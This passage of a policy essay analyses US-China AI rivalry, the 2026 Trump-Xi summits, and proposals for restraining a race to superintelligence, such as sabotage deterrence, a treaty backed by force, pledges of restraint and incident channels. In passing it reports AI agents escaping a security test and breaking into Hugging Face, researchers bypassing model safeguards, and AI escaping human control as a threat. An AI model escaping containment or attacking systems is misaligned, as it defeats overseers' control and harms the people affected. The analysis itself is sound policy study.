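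The case for racing also depends on whether a lead would last. Abiri reports that, on a ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If leads disappear that fast, a country gives up little by slowing down. Supporters of racing can reply that even a short lead would be decisive if AI began improving itself rapidly, and one ranking from early 2025 is not enough evidence to settle that question.

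### Do leaders' words follow the competition?

Much of the competition over AI began before the rhetoric about it. In 2017, before most American politicians were discussing AI, China announced its goal of leading the world in the technology by 2030. *The three main doctrines* quotes journalists who found that Biden's senior officials kept bringing up China whenever they spoke privately about AI. These officials were still trying to influence reporters, but their fear of falling behind was evidently more than public rhetoric.

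The companies' change of position in 2026 also suggests that rhetoric responds to events. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he called for a slowdown in September 2026 and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. By then AI systems had become much more capable and had begun breaking into other organisations' computers. If the companies had talked about China only to avoid regulation, they would be expected to have kept doing so.

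Governments and companies were already competing for chips, researchers and markets when American speakers added the idea that the winner would take everything, which makes compromise look irrational. That idea did not start the competition but probably influenced how it developed, and the critics' argument is strongest on this narrower point.

### The case against an agreement

The opposing argument is that conciliatory language is the greater danger. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would sign an agreement and cheat. They expect that American courts and agencies would enforce the limits at home, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese organisations ignored them. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would benefit from anything that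 slowed the United States.

Americans have some evidence that Chinese words and actions differ. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into roughly four. This espionage broke no agreement, since none covered it, but it gives Americans a reason to discount what Chinese leaders say about cooperation.

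Whether China would gain from a limit on AI depends on how the limit is designed. Suppose American AI scores 100 on some scale and Chinese AI scores 80. A ceiling of 100 for both would let China catch up. A freeze would keep China at 80 for as long as it lasted, just as the nuclear freeze that China has refused would keep its arsenal small. A rule that slowed both equally would preserve the gap. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about catching up is therefore strong against a ceiling, but it works against a freeze only if China cheats.

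Cheating would be hard to detect. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, and that there is nothing for an inspector to count. Rendall and his co-authors, who favour cooperation, agree that AI is difficult to count, and expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. This is the sceptics' best argument, and a friendlier tone would not make cheating easier to detect.

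As an alternative, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and expertise as broadly as possible. They cite alleged chip smuggling through Singapore, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services, as evidence that nobody could enforce an agreement. But these leaks also undermine a policy of denial. Dodge and Hochberg think the American advantage could last close to ten years with stricter enforcement.

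They also exaggerate how reliably the United States keeps its promises. Trump withdrew from the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement while inspectors were finding Iran in compliance, and American law did not stop him. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably worry that Washington would abandon an AI agreement once it had slowed China down.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is less hostile to diplomacy. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, wants the United States and China to talk and set up crisis channels but sign nothing binding. It fears that a useful dialogue might gradually lead to limits that only the United States would honour.

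R Street gives two historical warnings. Japan withdrew from the naval treaties in 1934, after the other powers had spent years designing fleets around them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a huge germ-weapons programme. The Soviet case is closer to AI, because the convention had no inspections and laboratories are easy to disguise. Japan withdrew publicly, so difficulty of verification cannot explain the failure of the naval treaties, although R Street lists it as a cause in both cases.

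### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, beginning in Beijing in May. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. R Street, apparently writing the week before the Beijing summit, said that AI might be discussed there and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the proposed talks. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) dates the launch of the formal AI dialogue to the September summit rather than the May one.

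In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More companies disclosed incidents over the summer, and by September prominent people in technology and politics were demanding stricter rules. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported on 14 September that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting.

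On the same day, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Less than two weeks later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Trump treated Xi with "unusual warmth", but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

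The two governments used different names for the technology. Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun calling all of it "super intelligence". The White House told reporters that Xi had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese text still used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both the Chinese and American texts referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests that officials had already held some talks.

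### The talks in Shenzhen

Between the second and third summits, Trump began to sound less dismissive. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

That month, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that runaway improvement in AI could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

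The essay is better evidence of Chinese thinking than a speech to foreigners, because the journal's main readers are party officials. But it required little sacrifice from the government, and a party that feared uncontrolled AI might still want to build powerful AI first. Even a sincere warning may not become policy, as Malenkov's retracted remark of 1954 showed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit and on the same day as their nuclear declaration with Putin. They held hands and briefly hugged, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. Trump told leaders at the summit that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*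 (2026).

His tone had therefore changed more than his position. In September he denied the danger, and in November he accepted that governments should manage it. In both months he insisted on American leadership, and he never offered to accept a binding limit.

The two governments' accounts of the September and November meetings differed in several ways:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
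|---|---|---|
| September: dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet again "by November 2026" | "AI Dialogue", to meet again "in November 2026" |
| September: communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: general aim | Trump said both leaders wanted "joint guardrails" but gave no details | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
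| November: military AI | Bessent said humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | No such agreement in the written statements |

The September differences were mostly about names, and the two governments clearly meant the same dialogue and the same channel. The difference over military AI is more serious. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent described the agreement in a television interview on 20 November. Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that eight days after the interview, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

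In November 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise, in writing, that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but requires less human control, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved". The public could easily expect more from such a promise than either government intends, as happened with the Basic Principles of 1972.

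### Tone, incidents and capabilities

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the three summits. Trump was still calling AI's dangers a hoax less than two weeks before, so a softer American line on them cannot explain it. Its purpose suggests that the incidents of the preceding summer were at least part of the reason for it, but the leaders had also planned a state visit and needed something to announce. A communication channel costs little and limits nobody's AI, which is why even R Street supports one.

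Trump's friendliness toward Xi may have helped too, though in the same month he was also confident of beating China and dismissive of the danger. A government can therefore use race rhetoric without being hostile to its rival, and an analyst who counted only slogans about winning would have missed how willing Trump was to talk.

AI may have come up before the May summit because of Mythos's new abilities, but the United States and China had already held formal talks about AI under Biden. At home, American officials did respond directly to AI capabilities. In June, after researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, the Commerce Department told the company to treat those models as subject to export controls. This was a step toward controlling dangerous AI, but the United States took it alone, and it kept the technology from China as well as from criminals.

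Trump's acceptance of guardrails has too many possible causes to separate. OpenAI disclosed more misbehaviour by its agents in October, Republicans lost ground in the November elections, and American officials were preparing for Shenzhen. These events and the remark all came before the two leaders talked about joint guardrails. The *Qiushi* essay cannot have caused the September agreements, because it appeared after them, and Chinese leaders had been calling for human control of AI well before that.

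The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the friendly meeting in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States may have meant the new limits as leverage, as a concession to hawks at home, or as a way to keep China behind. Chinese officials had to judge American intentions from a hug and new chip restrictions in the same week, and the restrictions had greater economic consequences.

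## Threat and reassurance in proposals for an AI agreement

The dialogue that Trump and Xi arranged in September 2026 leaves both countries free to build whatever AI they can. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to restrain them, which differ in what a government would say to its rival. The government could threaten to wreck the rival's most dangerous projects, offer a treaty and threaten anyone who defies it, or promise never to use its own AI to destroy the rival.

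### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known case for threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They predict that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, because the rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence.

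Each government would watch the other's AI developers, at first through espionage. It would look mainly for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects this would take months and be noticeable from outside.

A government that detected this would escalate in steps. It might begin by secretly sabotaging a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The early steps would show that the government was serious and give the rival a chance to stop.

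*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how governments could limit escalation. Governments would tell each other in advance what the steps of escalation would be, and keep discussing which projects they would not tolerate. They would avoid fortifying data centres in ways that looked like a drastic escalation. They would also accept inspections, so that no government had to rely on spies when deciding whether to attack.

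This threat of sabotage needs to come with an assurance, as the threats against North Korea and Iran did. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, a sabotaged project is worth -10, and stopping is worth 20 if its rival stops too. The state will stop only if it thinks sabotage has at least a 73 percent chance of working. If it expects the rival to carry on in secret, stopping might be worth nothing, which would raise the required chance to 91 percent. A believable promise of mutual restraint therefore allows a less reliable threat to succeed.

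### Would the threat work?

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM*. A rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing a line that others can see and everyone understands. The threatening state must be able and willing to act. The rival must weigh the penalty against the gain, and the penalty must be greater.

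Abecassis thinks the main problem is the line, because AI takes over research gradually and a rival could always claim that its latest step was a small one. Making an AI better at ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research. He also finds the argument about inspections circular, since a government would need inspections to see whether a rival had crossed the line but would have to make a successful threat to get them. Some people also expect a recursion to happen too fast for anyone to respond, perhaps within days or weeks.

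Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison has a weakness, because two governments could honestly disagree about whether an AI laboratory had automated its research, whereas everyone would notice if the power grid failed.

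Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project. Developers who discover a spoiled training run can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have damaged. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, but both kept developing AI, only more slowly.

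Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods. This is more modest than the claim that no power would dare to race. They also say that a rival that fortified its laboratories and refused to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. This repeats the mistake that the spiral model describes, since a frightened state would fortify its laboratories for the same reason as an aggressive one.

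Another objection is that the policy itself could start a war. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side scrutinises the other and misreads what it sees. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, this danger comes from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone announces a policy. They are partly right, because intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI and prepare cyberattacks anyway. But a leader who has publicly promised to sabotage a recursion will find it harder to ignore an uncertain report of one.

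Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects thousands of small advances that reach some fields years before others, with no moment at which one country could disarm the rest. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Erica Lonergan, who studies technology and international security, treats the sabotage argument as an example of hype. If they are right, the threat would risk war to prevent something unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, and point out that AI companies are planning for such automation.

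### A treaty backed by force

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting the race to superintelligence rather than policing its last stage. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt AI advances, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe. People could keep using existing AI.

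The treaty would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. They would need approval to use more than 10²² operations and could not exceed 10²⁴, which is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that might lead to superintelligence or help people evade the rules.

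Enforcement would begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt the forbidden project. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) includes destroying infrastructure among the options. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said more bluntly in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

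MIRI's researchers think the treaty has to affect countries that refuse to sign it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. A country outside the treaty has promised nothing, so its members could influence that country only with benefits and penalties. Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far higher than the risks governments accept from nuclear power.

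Abecassis's conditions support being open about force, since a threat cannot deter a country that has not heard it. He wants governments to draw the line at chip manufacturing or large data centres, which outsiders can see long before AI begins to automate research. A country that knew the rule in advance could avoid an attack by not building the data centre, but if the coalition kept its intentions secret, the country might not learn of them until it was bombed.

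The treaty offers more assurance than MAIM does, even though both could end in an airstrike. Inspectors could confirm that a country was complying, and the same limits would apply to the countries making the threat. But the treaty's governing council would at first consist of the United States and China. If one of them cheated, the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, and the treaty would do little to make that threat more credible. The threat would be more credible against a smaller country that hosted a forbidden data centre.

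*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes a less threatening approach, arguing that once leaders understand how dangerous a race would be for everyone, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". On this view a treaty would seldom need force, because no rational government would want to break it. That works only if leaders on both sides believe in the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist. A government that doubts the danger may see a public threat to bomb data centres as a plan to keep it behind.

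### Promises of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries if it seemed likely to build very powerful AI first. They worry that a rival might start a war to avoid "trampling", their term for an American attack on its survival. They want the United States to show that it would not trample rivals even if it could.

A promise of this kind is harder to make believable than a promise about missiles, because the government making it might become too powerful for any penalty to matter, and its leaders might change their aims or lose office. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals. It would give up 20 now to look peaceful and avoid a war while it was still vulnerable. A peaceful government would also give up 20, so rivals could not tell from the sacrifice which kind of government they faced.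 If breaking the promise meant a loss of 20 in reputation, the aggressive government would still come out 80 ahead, so only a penalty above 100 would deter it.

Patell and Guest therefore put little weight on signals that burden a government equally whatever it does later. They consider public pledges somewhat better, because breaking them damages a country's reputation, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it. They are more hopeful about escrow, in which a country hands over something valuable and loses it if it breaks its word. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy them.

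They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible. A developer might build AI that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuses to do so whoever asks. Engineers might build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Such steps resemble Gorbachev's removal of tanks from Central Europe, which protected NATO even if his intentions changed. But NATO could count tanks, and most of these guarantees would be much harder to check:

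| Measure | What a rival could check | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public or private assurances | What officials said, and whether they kept saying it | That later leaders will agree |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty in the published rules for an AI model's behaviour | The text | That the model obeys, and that the government has no altered copy |
| A stronger role for Congress in decisions to attack | The law | That a president will not evade it |
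| Chips in another country | Their number and location | That the United States could not manage without them or take them back |
| AI or weapons that cannot attack first | Very little with existing methods | That the limits work, and that no secret system lacks them |

A rival could read all of the law on war powers and still not know whether it would apply to an attack with new AI weapons. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required a president to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. The president can also keep some covert operations from most of Congress.

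These measures may not have to achieve as much as the table suggests, because a rival would be uncertain about several things at once. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI could give one country such dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 60 percent chance that it would then trample China. The combined risk is 15 percent. If they would start a war only above 10 percent, Washington could prevent it by persuading them that the chance of being trampled was 30 percent, which would lower the combined risk to 7.5 percent. If they were already certain of American dominance, the same persuasion would leave the risk at 30 percent, still above their threshold for war.

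A reassuring act can fail because the other side misreads it. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed crisis simulation he helped organise with American and Chinese participants. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Patell and Guest recognise a similar problem in their own proposals. If the Pentagon announced strict new rules for AI-designed weapons, other countries might conclude that the Pentagon would soon have such weapons.

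Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He accepts that they trust each other too little for a promise to be enough, so he would also disperse, hide and fortify data centres until no first strike could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the AI industry resilient.

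Mazarr's plan to fortify data centres is nearly the opposite of the MAIM proposal, in which both sides stay safe because their data centres are vulnerable. His plan is closer to nuclear deterrence, in which each superpower protected enough missiles to retaliate after an attack. But a fortified data centre would also protect a government that was secretly trying to gain dominance. The plan is therefore safer if AI advances gradually and more dangerous if it advances suddenly.

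### Confidence-building measures

Governments can reassure each other about accidents without settling any of this. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps to make rivals more transparent and misunderstandings less likely. She does not regard them as arms control, because they include no limits, verification or enforcement.

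By that standard the channel could still be useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese military network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing would urgently need to know whether Washington had sent them. They would have little reason to believe a denial alone, but one that came with technical records might be persuasive. Lonergan also points out that China warned in 2021 that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. Both governments therefore had a reason to want such a channel before the summits.

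Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the two countries' long-running maritime safety talks as a model. They conclude that such dialogues last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and gain something practical. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy suggests starting with the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, which threatens both governments. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the talks as a negotiation over limits, and describes even agreed red lines for AI cyberattacks as too much to hope for in the next phase.

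A proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, would have the United States and China tell each other about major training runs and new military AI. It is modelled on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to report nuclear accidents and give warning of some missile launches. Unlike a general assurance, these notices would contain facts that the other side could check against satellite pictures and intelligence. But under a policy of sabotage, the rival could also use them to decide what to attack and when. Governments that threaten each other's data centres will therefore be reluctant to exchange this information, even though it would reassure both.

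### Private developers and hidden progress

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) take several differences between AI and nuclear weapons from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development and compete with one another. Nuclear weapons also need large facilities, while some advances in AI come from small laboratories.

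A president who promises restraint is therefore making a promise about companies he may not control. Patell and Guest add that rivals may not distinguish the companies from the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as part of American state power. A law restricting the companies would be good evidence of restraint, because the government would have to give something up to pass it and foreigners could read it.

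Threats have a similar difficulty, because a threatened government might hesitate to stop its companies for fear of giving up its chance to win. Private development thus makes both threats and reassurance harder to use, without clearly favouring either.

Software progress is harder to see than missiles, which also weakens both threat and reassurance. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the similar SS-25 by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable instrument can show whether an AI system is dangerous.

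Chips are easier to track than research. Scher says that one advanced AI chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. He estimates that about three factories make the essential part of nearly all such chips. But he calls verification of a research ban "one of the weak points in our current plan". Researchers could discover a more efficient training method without inspectors seeing it, then use it to train a dangerous model on fewer chips.

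A threat to attack when software reaches a certain ability is especially risky, because a mistaken report could start a war. Limits on chips are more practical than such a threat or a guarantee about what an AI model will never do. A government could offer these limits as reassurance or enforce them with threats.

### How growing computing power shortens a deal

AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this affects a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. In the model, the follower gets 81 percent of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes twelve months instead of six.

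Both countries then agree to pause, but keep buying chips. Computing power doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed, so research speed doubles every year. A country that cheats after two years has sixteen times the computing power it had at the start and can do research four times as fast. By then, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up in secret.

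Inspectors must therefore find a secret project sooner. To have an 80 percent chance of finding it before it succeeds, they need about a 13 percent chance of detection each month if the project takes twelve months, and about 24 percent if it takes six. The higher rate requires more inspectors and more access. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

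If the two countries also carry out equal amounts of safety research and can verify it, the agreement would last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the original 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, about twice as long as the longest of these periods.

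These dates come from assumed values for what each country would gain or lose, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. He assumes that the leader, if it cheated, would always need twelve months to gain a decisive advantage, and the agreement could fail sooner if that period also shrank. He counts the resources that inspections would use but leaves out what they might reveal to an enemy, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. On the other hand, the agreement weakens over time because chips accumulate, and this would slow down or stop if the two countries also agreed to limit their stocks of chips.

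Fast change is a problem both for reassurance by small steps and for sabotage that escalates in stages. Osgood's method relies on repeated gestures, and governments may not have time for many of them. Each stage of sabotage also takes time to carry out and interpret.

Speed is a reason for both sides to agree on a response in advance, but that response need not be violent. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating resumes its own development. That threat is easier to believe than the threat of an airstrike on a nuclear power, and it applies only if someone cheats. But if both countries resume, they are racing again, with more chips than before.

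### A danger that both sides face

Unlike a nuclear arsenal, which normally threatens the other side, a superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten the country that built it, which is why Scher calls it "self-destructive". Leaders who believed this would have a reason to stop developing it even if no one threatened them, and a reason to trust that rivals who believed it would stop too. They would then reassure each other largely by showing evidence of the danger and of their compliance.

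The belief can have the opposite effect if only one government holds it. That government would fear its rival's project even if the rival's intentions were peaceful. A promise not to dominate other countries, even one backed by chips in escrow, would not protect it from an accident. The government would want the project stopped, and might threaten sabotage if persuasion failed. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, would gravely worry even a country's allies for this reason.

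Reassurance is therefore the better approach when both governments recognise that the technology itself is dangerous, and threats are better when only one does. In either case, the danger makes limits on building superintelligence more valuable than promises about how a country would use it.
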